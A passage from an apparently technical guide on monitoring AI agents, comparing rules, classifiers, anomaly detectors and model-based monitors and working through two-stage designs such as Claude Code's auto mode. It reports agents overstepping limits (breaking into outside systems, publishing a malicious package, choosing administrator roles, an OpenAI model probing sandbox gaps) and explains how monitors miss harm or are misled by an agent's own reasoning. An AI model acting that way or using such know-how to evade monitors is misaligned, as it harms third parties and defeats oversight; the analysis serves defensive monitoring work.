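In both cases the number of harmful calls missed each day rises from 2 to 14. A team that tracks only the total number of alarms would hardly notice, because the total falls only from 144 to 132 for the rules within the budget. The number of alarms that reviewers confirm falls from 18 to 6, but it would fall by the same amount if the rules still worked and harm had become a third as common. To tell whether the rules are failing or harm has become rarer, the team has to run the rules on calls it already knows are harmful.

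Harmless agents that retry can make this worse by adding false alarms. If each of the 126 false alarms led to one more, precision in the last row would fall to 2.3%.

### Why past incidents overstate future recall

Suppose engineers write rules after studying 30 past incidents, then test the rules on those 30 and 10 others. The rules catch all 30 of the incidents the engineers studied but only 6 of the other 10. Recall across all 40 is 90%, but the better estimate of recall on new incidents is 60%. With only ten cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

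Even the 60% may be too high. A team knows only about incidents that somebody noticed, perhaps because a rule matched them, so the test set leaves out harm that no rule matched and no user reported. The incidents are also older than the traffic the rules will monitor, so they can't include anything an attacker or a newly trained model has started doing since.

OpenAI's test of its new safeguards has some of these limits. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards, which included a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of single actions, caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is useful evidence that OpenAI fixed a known problem, but weaker evidence about new problems, because it had rebuilt the safeguards in response to incidents like these. The model also didn't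 always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

A held-out test avoids the most obvious bias by using cases that the people who wrote the rules have never seen. A team can make one by splitting incidents by date, for example by writing rules from those before June and testing them on later ones. This shows how quickly the rules go out of date, but few teams have enough recent incidents to do it, so somebody usually has to invent harmful cases. Gomes and McPeak had 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions and still needed synthetic ones, because the worst actions were too rare in normal use.

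### Finding weaknesses, fixing them and testing again

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, used a held-out set in a two-week pilot with Anthropic in 2026. The company red-teamed auto mode, a model-based monitor, by attacking it to find weaknesses. The same design would work for rules. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes inserting failures of different severity into real coding sessions, so that a harmful step appeared in the middle of ordinary work.

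Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved changes. Apollo Research tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

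The held-out result matters most, because Anthropic could have reduced misses on the shared attacks just by fitting the classifier to them. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the held-out set, but we can estimate it roughly. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those and miss about 18 of the other 880, for a miss rate of about 7.8%. So most of the improvement probably carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Both companies stand to gain from a good result, since Anthropic sells the product and Apollo Research is offering similar tests to other developers.

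The published results don't include the false positive rate before and after the fix. Reducing misses from 12% to 7% raises recall from 88% to 93%, which improves the likelihood ratio by only about 6%. If the fix had also raised the false positive rate from 0.40% to 0.43%, precision would have fallen. A team that copies this design should rerun its harmless sessions along with the attacks.

Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic. The testers built the attacks to find where the classifier fails, and the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate also depends on the mix of harms. If a monitor misses 2% of attempts to leak secrets and 22% of careless deletions, a test set with three leaks for every deletion gives a miss rate of 7%. If four out of five harmful actions in real use are careless deletions, the same monitor will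 miss 18% of harmful actions. A synthetic test is better for comparing two versions of a monitor on the same attacks than for estimating the miss rate in real use.

Test sets also go out of date. When Cursor changed the categories of behaviour its monitor should recognise, Gomes and McPeak had to relabel or rebuild their tests to avoid measuring the monitor against an old policy. Apollo Research plans to repeat its tests when developers release new versions of their monitors or models become riskier.

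### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to write rules about effects and destinations. Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to judge an action's real-world impact rather than the command's surface text. For example, before an agent uploads code, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine or a leak. A rule engine could use such a check too, but it would need an up-to-date record of which destinations the company trusts. A rule about publishing also fires late, when there are fewer chances left to stop the harm. Apollo Research says that monitors that step in earlier, when an agent first introduces a risky change, may instead block too much work that would never have led to harm.

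Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) describe a method in *Summiting the Pyramid* for writing rules that are harder to evade. The engineer looks for traces that a technique leaves no matter how someone carries it out, then chooses those most specific to harmful behaviour, putting resistance to evasion ahead of accuracy. The engineer adds exceptions for harmless work last, and these should depend on values that an attacker would find hard to change. For an agent, an exception for a repository the company owns is therefore safer than one for any folder called "test", because the agent can create a folder with that name.

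Traces that appear in every version of a harmful action often appear in harmless work too. Suppose the company replaces its narrow rules with broader ones that keep a recall of 70% but wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless calls. The broader rules raise 14 true alarms and 500 false ones a day, so their precision is 2.7%, compared with 4.5% for the narrow rules after adaptation. A team that chose rules by precision alone would therefore keep the narrow ones, even though the broader ones catch more than twice as much harm. *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* adds methods for reducing such false alarms by using context and techniques that occur together, but a rule that waits for several steps can't stop harm that takes only one step.

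Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whatever form its actions take, unless every step is permitted. But they take work to maintain. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A persistent model may also look for gaps in the boundary, as an OpenAI model did.

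Default denial works well against new forms of harm but causes many false alarms. If only 1% of the company's harmless calls are missing from the allow list, default denial blocks about 10,000 of them a day. Users may then add broad entries, like the interpreter rules that many Claude Code users have written. Auto mode sets such entries aside, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous entries will inevitably be incomplete. Default denial therefore makes most sense for a few tools whose ordinary uses a team can list, such as those that change a live database.

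Regularly retiring rules frees reviewers' time for new rules, though it doesn't raise recall by itself. *APHRODITE*, a 2006 design for reducing false alarms in network monitoring, describes a common practice of switching off signatures for weaknesses that don't exist on the monitored network. A company could likewise retire a rule about a cloud service that its agents can no longer reach. Before retiring a rule, it should test the rule on an example of the harm it is meant to catch, because some rules never worked and need repair instead. Uetz and colleagues found that 12 of their 292 rules failed to detect what they were written to detect.

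### What brittle rules still catch

A rule that small changes can defeat can still be useful, because much of the harm that agents do comes from carelessness or mistakes, and a careless agent has no reason to avoid the rules. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, and another that tried to restructure a live database. Commands like these often have a familiar form that a rule can match.

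Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose an administrator role with full control of the cloud account. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A simple rule could have matched the administrator role by name, or flagged any command that affects more than a hundred pods. In the third case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent, only trying to get its work done, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A rule would have needed to check the destination to catch that.

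Such rules also take few resources to run. Suppose 15 of the company's 20 daily harmful calls are careless and the other 5 come from an attacker who knows the rules. If the rules catch 90% of the careless calls and none of the attacker's, they still stop 13 or 14 harmful calls a day. Overall recall is then about 68%, even though recall against the attacker is zero. The attacker's five calls could do more damage than the 15 careless ones, so the team should measure recall separately for careless and deliberate harm.

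## Deciding when a learned or model-based monitor does better

Whether an upload is a leak or a routine backup often depends on what the user asked for, but an engineer has to write a rule's condition before the user makes the request. Learned and model-based monitors base part of the decision on labelled examples, a record of normal work, or a language model's reading of the session. They can separate some actions that a rule would treat the same, but they make their own mistakes and need data or a language model that rules don't.

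### How the alternatives reach a verdict

To build a classifier, a team labels examples as harmful or harmless and trains a model until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier then scores each new action and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold the team has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the written policy. It infers the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, so the team has to retrain it if the policy changes.

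An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. A team might record a month of sessions, note which tool calls usually follow which, and raise an alarm for any sequence absent from the recording. The detector needs no examples of harm, which helps when harm is rare. But the recording must be free of misbehaviour, because the detector will treat everything in it as normal.

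A model-based monitor receives instructions, often a written policy, along with the action and some of the transcript, and writes a verdict. A team can change the policy by editing a paragraph. OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that change quickly, for nuanced policies, and for risks with too few examples to train a classifier. It also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its product launches. If the imaginary company's monitor reads 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for each of its million daily calls, at $1 per million tokens, the reading costs $5,000 a day.

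*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applies rules to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The method has four steps.

1. An engineer defines "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, asking for personal information or discussing taxation. The paper uses 23.
2. For each element, a language model writes about 300 short examples. The monitored model rewrites them under an instruction to think about that element, and software records its activations.
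3. A small classifier learns to recognise each element from the activations.
4. An engineer combines the elements into rules. For example, the rule for a tax scam requires both a threat and taxation.

An engineer can change GAVEL's rules without retraining anything, and each alarm shows which elements triggered it. In the tests, GAVEL added less than 1% to the model's running time. But it requires access to the model's activations, which a company using a model through an API usually doesn't have. Its elements describe conversations, so a team with coding agents would have to define its own.

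GAVEL's results show how much the choice of harmless data matters. Rozenfeld and colleagues had a language model write 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics for each of nine kinds of misuse, and GAVEL flagged almost none of them. When they ran it on 1,000 conversations from two existing collections, it flagged 0.8% of those from one and 8.8% of those from the other. At 90% recall, its likelihood ratio would be about 110 on the first collection and 10 on the second. Ordinary conversations may contain combinations that nobody thought of when writing the test. For instance, GAVEL's phishing rule fires if the model creates content and tells somebody to click a link, which could also describe writing an ordinary newsletter.

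| Monitor | Examples it needs | What it must be able to read | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | None to run, some to test | The fields of the tool call | Under a millisecond; engineers' time for tuning |
| Trained classifier | Thousands, both harmful and harmless | The same information as in the training examples | Fast to run; labelling and retraining are expensive |
| Anomaly detector | A clean record of normal work | Sequences of past calls | Usually fast; reviewers spend time on harmless oddities |
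| Model-based monitor | None to run, some to test | The policy, the user's request and the transcript | Slower, and every check uses compute |
| Rules over activations | About 300 generated texts per element | The model's internal activations | Very little extra time; setting it up takes expertise |

### Why anomaly detection seldom reached operational use

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but hardly anybody ran one in practice. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why by looking at what made intrusion detection different from areas where machine learning was succeeding, such as product recommendations and spam filtering.

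One difference between intrusion detection and product recommendation is how much harm errors do. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. An error rate that would be excellent for recommending books can therefore make an intrusion detector useless. Sommer and Paxson cited Axelsson's base-rate argument on this point.

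Labelled data was also scarce. Companies rarely shared their traffic because it contained private information, and the public test sets were old and artificial. A spam filter learns from many examples of both wanted and unwanted messages, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and has to recognise attacks by their absence from the training data. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding new things.

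Normal traffic also changes a great deal from hour to hour, even on one network, in the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs. A detector with a narrow definition of normal raises constant false alarms, but broadening the definition lets attacks through.

The most important objection for agents is that unusual activity isn't necessarily harmful. An anomaly detector can report that a computer did something new, but the analyst needs to know whether that activity broke the organisation's rules. File sharing might be routine at a university and forbidden at a bank. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap, and advised researchers to choose a narrow kind of attack and to find out why a detector works before trusting its scores.

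### Learning the normal behaviour of an agent

An agent with a fixed job should suit anomaly detection better than a whole network. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested anomaly detection on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. TraceAegis uses normal runs to identify which tools come before others, and splits each run into short units. A language model then summarises when each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new run raises an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit or if the conditions for a familiar one don't hold. The second check addresses the semantic gap, since it can catch a normal sequence of calls that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

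Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with five language models that judged the same runs without learned rules. They tested TraceAegis with each of the five models on the two agents, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher in all ten comparisons.

The accuracy figures imply that about half the test runs were abnormal, so the likelihood ratio can be calculated from precision. It improved in only five of the ten comparisons. In the hospital test, the model GPT-OSS-120B alone caught 78% of abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 2% of normal ones, a ratio of 39. With TraceAegis, it caught 97% but wrongly flagged about 8%, a ratio of 13. If 1 run in 1,000 were abnormal, adding TraceAegis would lower precision from 3.8% to 1.3%. With another model, DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis raised the ratio from 16 to 29. Learned rules reliably caught more abnormal runs, but they made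 alarms more trustworthy only with some models. An F1 score from a balanced test obscures this because it weights false alarms as if half of all traffic were harmful.

Both simulated agents follow a set order of steps, and a normal hospital run averages fewer than five tool calls. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis inside a technology company, where it detected 132 of 140 planted changes to the order of an agent's steps. That agent also had a fixed workflow, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal runs raised an alarm. A coding agent might run tests before editing, after editing or not at all, so Sommer and Paxson's point about varied traffic probably applies fully to it.

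### What changes when the monitor can read intent

A language model removes some of the obstacles Sommer and Paxson describe. It can interpret most commands without a local record of normal work, so it doesn't need to raise an alarm just because a command hasn't appeared before. It can also compare an action with the request behind it, which narrows the semantic gap more than anything available in 2010. For example, if a user asks an agent to replace an expired key, the model can identify opening the credentials file as part of the job.

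Labels are still scarce, but the shortage now affects testing a monitor more than building one. A team can write a prompt in an afternoon and still have almost no real harmful sessions to test it on. Errors also still cause problems, although responses such as deny-and-continue make each false alarm less disruptive.

Cheap models may not identify intent reliably. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair were to the same kind of task, but only one contained misbehaviour, such as insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong answer, or gaming the way a task is scored. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to flag more harmless responses (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54), so much of the difference between the models lay in how readily they flagged a response.

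Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The monitors either gave only a verdict or also had to quote evidence for it.

| Monitor | Verdict only: recall, false positive rate | Ratio | With quoted evidence: recall, false positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85%, 36% | 2.4 | 93%, 58% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83%, 41% | 2.0 | 87%, 53% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64%, 32% | 2.0 | 75%, 50% | 1.5 |
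| Qwen3-14B | 70%, 39% | 1.8 | 80%, 36% | 2.2 |

Asking for evidence raised recall for all four models but lowered the likelihood ratio for three, so a team that measured only recall would have chosen the worse prompt for those three.

These ratios are low partly because the harmless responses are hard to tell from harmful ones, since many came from prompts designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Yang and colleagues also chose mostly inexpensive models from 2025, and most of their samples are answers or pieces of code rather than long agent sessions. The judge in StepShield, which read agents' actions, had a ratio of 17. Yang and colleagues' benchmark is better evidence about the trade-off between the two errors than about what a strong model can do in December 2026.

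Yang and colleagues also trained their own classifiers. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B caught 85% of insecure code and wrongly flagged 40% of secure code. After training on labelled examples of both, it caught 99.7% and wrongly flagged 2.9%, which raised the likelihood ratio from 2 to 34. But on code that gamed its scoring, which the training hadn't covered, the share it caught fell from 57% to 10%.

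They treat this as a failure to generalise, which is correct for recall. But the false positive rate on the same samples fell by a larger factor, from 47% to 1%, so the likelihood ratio rose from 1.2 to about 10. The trained classifier's few alarms were much more reliable, but it missed nine in ten cases. Reviewers would see only the improvement, because they see the alarms and not the misses.

### When simple features beat a prompted model

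In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared rules, a trained classifier and prompted models on the same evidence. They generated artificial trading records and had each monitor judge whether a marked trade belonged to a manipulation scheme, such as placing large orders and then cancelling them. Each monitor could see up to four records on either side of the trade. Half of the 900 marked trades were manipulative.

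The classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. It used 17 numbers calculated from the visible records and learned from 900 other labelled trades. The rules used fixed thresholds, and the language models had only written descriptions of the schemes.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision in the test | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 90% | 9.4 |
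| Fixed rules | 72% | 80% | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 63% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 62% | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 60% | 1.5 |

The ratios are approximate because the paper averages its results over 45 groups of trades. Kimi K3 had the highest F1 score of the language models, slightly above the rules' score, but its alarms were the least informative of all.

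The logistic regression was trained on examples from the same generator as the test, an advantage it might not have in a real market. One scheme, trading just before the close to move the final price, depended on where a trading period ended, which the visible records didn't include. The logistic regression still identified this scheme perfectly, so it had probably learned a regularity of the generator. The result supports using a classifier when a harm has a stable, measurable pattern and labels are plentiful, but it doesn't establish that a classifier using 17 numbers would beat a language model on coding sessions.

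The language models relied on shortcuts too. Their F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when Luo and colleagues replaced account names that hinted at a trader's role with neutral ones. Agents' transcripts contain similar hints in the names of files, branches and accounts. A team should test a model-based monitor with neutral names, because these hints may otherwise inflate its score.

A separate experiment supports using rules for fixed limits. A simulated trader had submitted 256 orders, and the simulator's rule engine had rejected half of them. Language models then received the rules, the account's state and each order, and judged whether the order was acceptable. They approved between 6% and 20% of the orders the engine had rejected. All of these mistakes concerned cash, holdings or borrowing, which take some arithmetic to check, and none involved the limit on daily price changes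 or the ban on same-day resale. The rule engine can't make these errors, because its calculation defines what is acceptable. A cap on an agent's spending or on the number of files it may delete is the same kind of rule.

### How context helps a monitor and how it misleads one

Luo and colleagues repeated the order check with the trader's own explanation added. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders without the explanation and 19 with it. When the prompt also told Claude Fable to check the order explicitly, it wrongly approved only 2. It never rejected an acceptable order in any version. The effect wasn't clear for the other three models, but a trader or an agent that is wrong about its own action can mislead some monitors by explaining it.

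Anthropic found the same problem in real incidents. In 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises, where a model has to attack a practice target and retrieve a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In September, Anthropic replayed three of these incidents through monitors that hadn't been running at the time. The monitors included the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, using a prompted language model followed by a second filter.

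| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | What the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository | 66% | About 1% of actions; about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the practice target's | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| An internal research model broke into unrelated systems | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

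In the Mythos 5 case, the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which led the offline monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the monitor was given only the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about fifty times as many actions. In the research model's case, the tool calls and results alone didn't trigger the monitor, but what the model wrote about the harm did. A team that always removed the reasoning would have caught the first incident and probably missed the second.

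The monitor could judge each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either version looked harmful. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also double the compute. It would nearly double the false alarms too if the monitor mostly misjudged different transcripts with the reasoning than without it. Anthropic doesn't report a false positive rate for either version, so we can't tell from the replays whether the extra catches justify the added compute and false alarms.

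Another experiment suggests why removing the reasoning helped. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions. The tool results contained the evidence, but the earlier transcript had supplied an explanation for it. A monitor that reads the whole transcript can adopt the same explanation.

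A monitor's instructions are also part of its context. Anthropic suggests that auto mode denied so little in the research model's case because it is instructed not to block intended security exercises, and this session looked unusually like one. The same instruction prevents false alarms when an exercise is confined to its practice target. The monitor lacked a reliable statement of which systems the model had permission to attack. It would make sense to get such facts from the user or the company's records, and to treat the agent's statements about them as claims to check.

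The percentages in the table are per action, not per session. Auto mode asks a person after three denials in a row. If denials occurred at random, a rate of 66% would produce three in a row after about seven actions on average, and a rate of 55% after about eleven. At 7%, it would take about 3,100 actions, more than the 1,881 in the whole Mythos 5 session. Real denials cluster, and each one changes what the agent does next. In Anthropic's limited tests, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack after a block, whereas Mythos 5 often tried a variation and was denied again.

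All three transcripts contain serious harm, so the replays measure only recall. Anthropic also tested the classifiers that detect cyberattacks by users of its public models, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. That looks like better recall than either of the other monitors had, but many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was doing the exercise it had been given. The classifiers would therefore flag harmless exercises heavily too, and Anthropic doesn't use them, or auto mode, in such evaluations because they flag so much. Their likelihood ratio is probably close to 1 within security exercises, but it could be very high in ordinary office work, where hardly anyone attacks a computer.

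### Choosing by the likelihood ratio on real traffic

The imaginary company's reviewers can read 144 alarms a day, and 20 of its million daily calls are harmful. At that base rate, any monitor with 90% recall needs a likelihood ratio of about 7,000 to stay within the reviewers' limit, whether it uses rules, a classifier or the best available language model. Most of the ratios in the comparisons above lie between 1 and 40. They might be much higher on ordinary work, since several of the tests used harmless examples that were hard to tell from harmful ones. GAVEL's results on natural conversations show that they can also be lower.

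A team therefore has to compare monitors on its own harmless traffic and on the same set of harmful sessions. Suppose the company's rules flag 0.5% of harmless calls, and a model-based monitor with the same recall flags 0.1%. The model would raise 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 5,000. At five minutes per alarm, that saves 333 hours of review a day, so even at $5,000 a day the model would cost about $15 per hour saved. If the model flagged 0.6%, it would still cost $5,000 a day but raise 1,000 more false alarms than the rules. The choices below are starting points for such a comparison.

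| Situation | Monitor to try first | Main thing to test |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed prohibition that the monitor can check from the call or from stored data, such as a spending limit or a protected folder | Rules | Whether harmless work also meets the condition |
| The same action is allowed or forbidden depending on authorisation or earlier events | Model-based monitor | Verdicts with and without the agent's own reasoning |
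| A common, stable kind of harm with thousands of reliable labels | Trained classifier | Recall on kinds of harm that the training left out |
| An agent that repeats one fixed workflow, with few or no examples of harm | Anomaly detector or learned behavioural rules | False alarms on rare but legitimate runs |
| Harm in what a model writes, where the team can read the model's activations | Rules over activations | False alarms on ordinary conversations |

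## Combining a cheap filter with a careful second check

At the imaginary company's base rate, a monitor with 90% recall needs a likelihood ratio of about 7,000 to keep its alarms within the reviewers' limit. Few single monitors come close to that, but two used in sequence might reach it. In a two-stage monitor, a fast first check screens everything and passes only what it flags to a slower, more careful second check. Reviewers see only what both checks flag.

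### Why a poor alarm can be a good filter

An alarm takes up a person's time, so a reasonable share of alarms must be true. A filter only decides what goes to the next check, so its precision matters much less. It has to pass on nearly all harmful actions and remove enough harmless ones to make the next check practical to run.

Only 0.36% of the calls flagged by the company's original rules are harmful, so the rules are too unreliable to serve as alarms on their own. They can still serve as a first filter, because they flag 18 of the 20 harmful calls each day and remove 99.5% of the harmless ones. A model-based monitor that costs $5,000 a day to run on all one million calls would cost about $25 to run on the 5,018 that the rules flag, and the other 995,000 would go ahead without waiting for it.

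Even the rule that detected administration instead of harm could be useful as a first filter, because it would narrow the traffic to administrative sessions, which the second check could then sort into harmful and harmless. The pattern rules in StepShield would make a much worse filter. They flagged most of the harmless cases too, so most of the traffic would still need the second check, and the rogue cases that the rules missed would never reach it.

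No later stage can recover those misses, which is why teams usually tune the first check for high recall and accept many false positives.

A language model can also do the first check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse immediately after it responds. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes only a short extra instruction and a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

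If Anthropic used this assessment to choose what the stronger classifier reads, that classifier would read only about 1% of harmless conversations. It would also lose 22% of its flags, most of them lower-priority. The 78% it would keep measures agreement between two monitors, and the stronger one makes mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified.

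### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the first check has recall r₁ and false positive rate f₁. The second catches a share r₂ of the harmful calls that reach it and wrongly flags a share f₂ of the harmless calls that reach it. Then:

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

odds after both checks = b / (1 − b) × r₁ / f₁ × r₂ / f₂

The likelihood ratios of the two checks multiply, so two mediocre monitors can together make a good one. The second check's base rate is the first check's precision, which is much higher than the first check's base rate.

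Suppose the company sends every call its rules flag to a model that catches 90% of the harmful calls it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful calls per day | Harmless calls per day | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the rules | 18 | about 5,000 | 0.36% |
| Flagged by the rules and the model | about 16 | about 100 | 14% |

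The rules have a likelihood ratio of 180 and the model has one of 45, for a combined ratio of 8,100. The 116 remaining alarms fit within the reviewers' limit of 144 a day. If the model ran alone, with the same error rates on all traffic, it would raise 20,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be true.

Adding the second check lowers recall from 90% to 81%. A third stage that also caught 90% of the harmful calls that reached it would lower recall to 73%. A team that worries more about misses than false alarms can run the two monitors side by side and raise an alarm when either one fires. If their errors are independent, the pair would catch 99% of the harmful calls but also raise about 25,000 false alarms a day.

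### When both checks make the same mistakes

The two-stage formulas are exact if the team measures r₂ and f₂ on calls that the first check has already flagged. Measuring them on a general test set is easier, but multiplying those figures by the first check's rates assumes that the two checks are independent among harmful calls and among harmless ones. This means that once we know whether a call is harmful, the first check's verdict doesn't help us predict the second's.

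This assumption is often too optimistic about harmless calls. A rule and a language model may both flag an agent that decrypts a browser's stored logins to automate the browser, and for the same reason. Suppose the company's model flags 2% of all harmless calls but 20% of those that the rules flag. The pipeline then raises 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100, and its precision is 1.6% instead of 14%. In the worst case, the model flags every harmless call that the rules flag, so it removes no false alarms.

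Among harmful calls, it helps if both checks catch the same ones. If the model catches all the harmful calls that the rules catch, recall stays at 90%. If the two checks have no missed calls in common, it falls to 80%. The range is wider for weaker checks. Two checks that each catch 60% of harmful calls could together catch anywhere from 20% to 60%.

A good second check therefore flags the harmful actions that the first check caught but clears the harmless ones it flagged by mistake. The best way to do this is probably to give the second check relevant information that the first lacks, such as the user's request. A second model that reads the same misleading text may repeat the first one's mistake. For example, an offline monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that the internet was a simulation, and another monitor reading the same reasoning might have accepted it too.

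### How auto mode decides

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages, and a set of rules decides which tool calls reach it. Anthropic describes the process as follows.

1. Rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with any narrow commands the user has permitted.
2. Rules also allow edits to files inside the project folder, since the user can review those through version control.
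3. Everything else goes to a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the design. This includes shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents, which are agents that take on part of the main agent's work. The model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If the model's answer is to block, it receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. Auto mode denies the call only if this second answer is also to block.

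The allow-rules are also a filter, and they can cause misses. For instance, if an agent writes insecure code into a project file, neither stage of the classifier examines the edit. Anthropic leaves it to whoever reviews the code to catch that kind of harm.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that its claims, such as that the user has already approved a deletion, can't influence the classifier's decision. It removes the results because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an outsider. If an agent reads such a file and then tries to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can detect the danger from the call alone. A separate probe scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious.

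Leaving out the tool results also hides useful evidence. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. But when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help exceeds what the user authorised. Showing the classifier only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

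Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent. A classifier that sees only the subagent would treat those instructions as a user's request, and so treat everything in them as authorised. Auto mode checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and reviews the subagent's actions before returning its results.

When both stages use the same input, the second takes little compute because it can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing. Its more careful reasoning can correct errors from the first stage's quicker check, but it can't make up for evidence missing from the input.

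### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on its employees' real tool calls, on real overeager actions and on synthetic attempts to leak data. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the results on real calls and real overeager actions.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
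| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 208 |
| Precision if 1 call in 1,000 is harmful | 1.1% | 17% |

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, not something Anthropic measured. If 1 call in 100 were harmful, the combined precision of the two stages would be 68%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 2%. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include those that the allow-rules would have let through. If they do, the false positive rate among the calls that reach the classifier is higher than 0.4%.

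Dividing the combined rates by the first stage's rates shows how the second stage performs on the calls it receives. It clears about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage flags, but also about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the synthetic leaks that the first stage caught. Out of 52 overeager actions, the first stage therefore missed three or four, and the second cleared another five or six. A sample of 52 leaves all these shares quite uncertain.

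In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's history on the server. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic reports that it hasn't found a change to the prompt that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

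Adding the second stage can still be worthwhile. Out of a million calls that include 1,000 harmful ones, the first stage alone would stop 934 harmful calls and wrongly block about 85,000 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 830 and wrongly block about 4,000. The second stage therefore prevents about 780 false denials for each harmful call it releases. If a false denial delays the agent by one minute, as in the earlier example of deny-and-continue, the first stage alone would be better only if an average harmful call did more damage than 13 hours of lost work.

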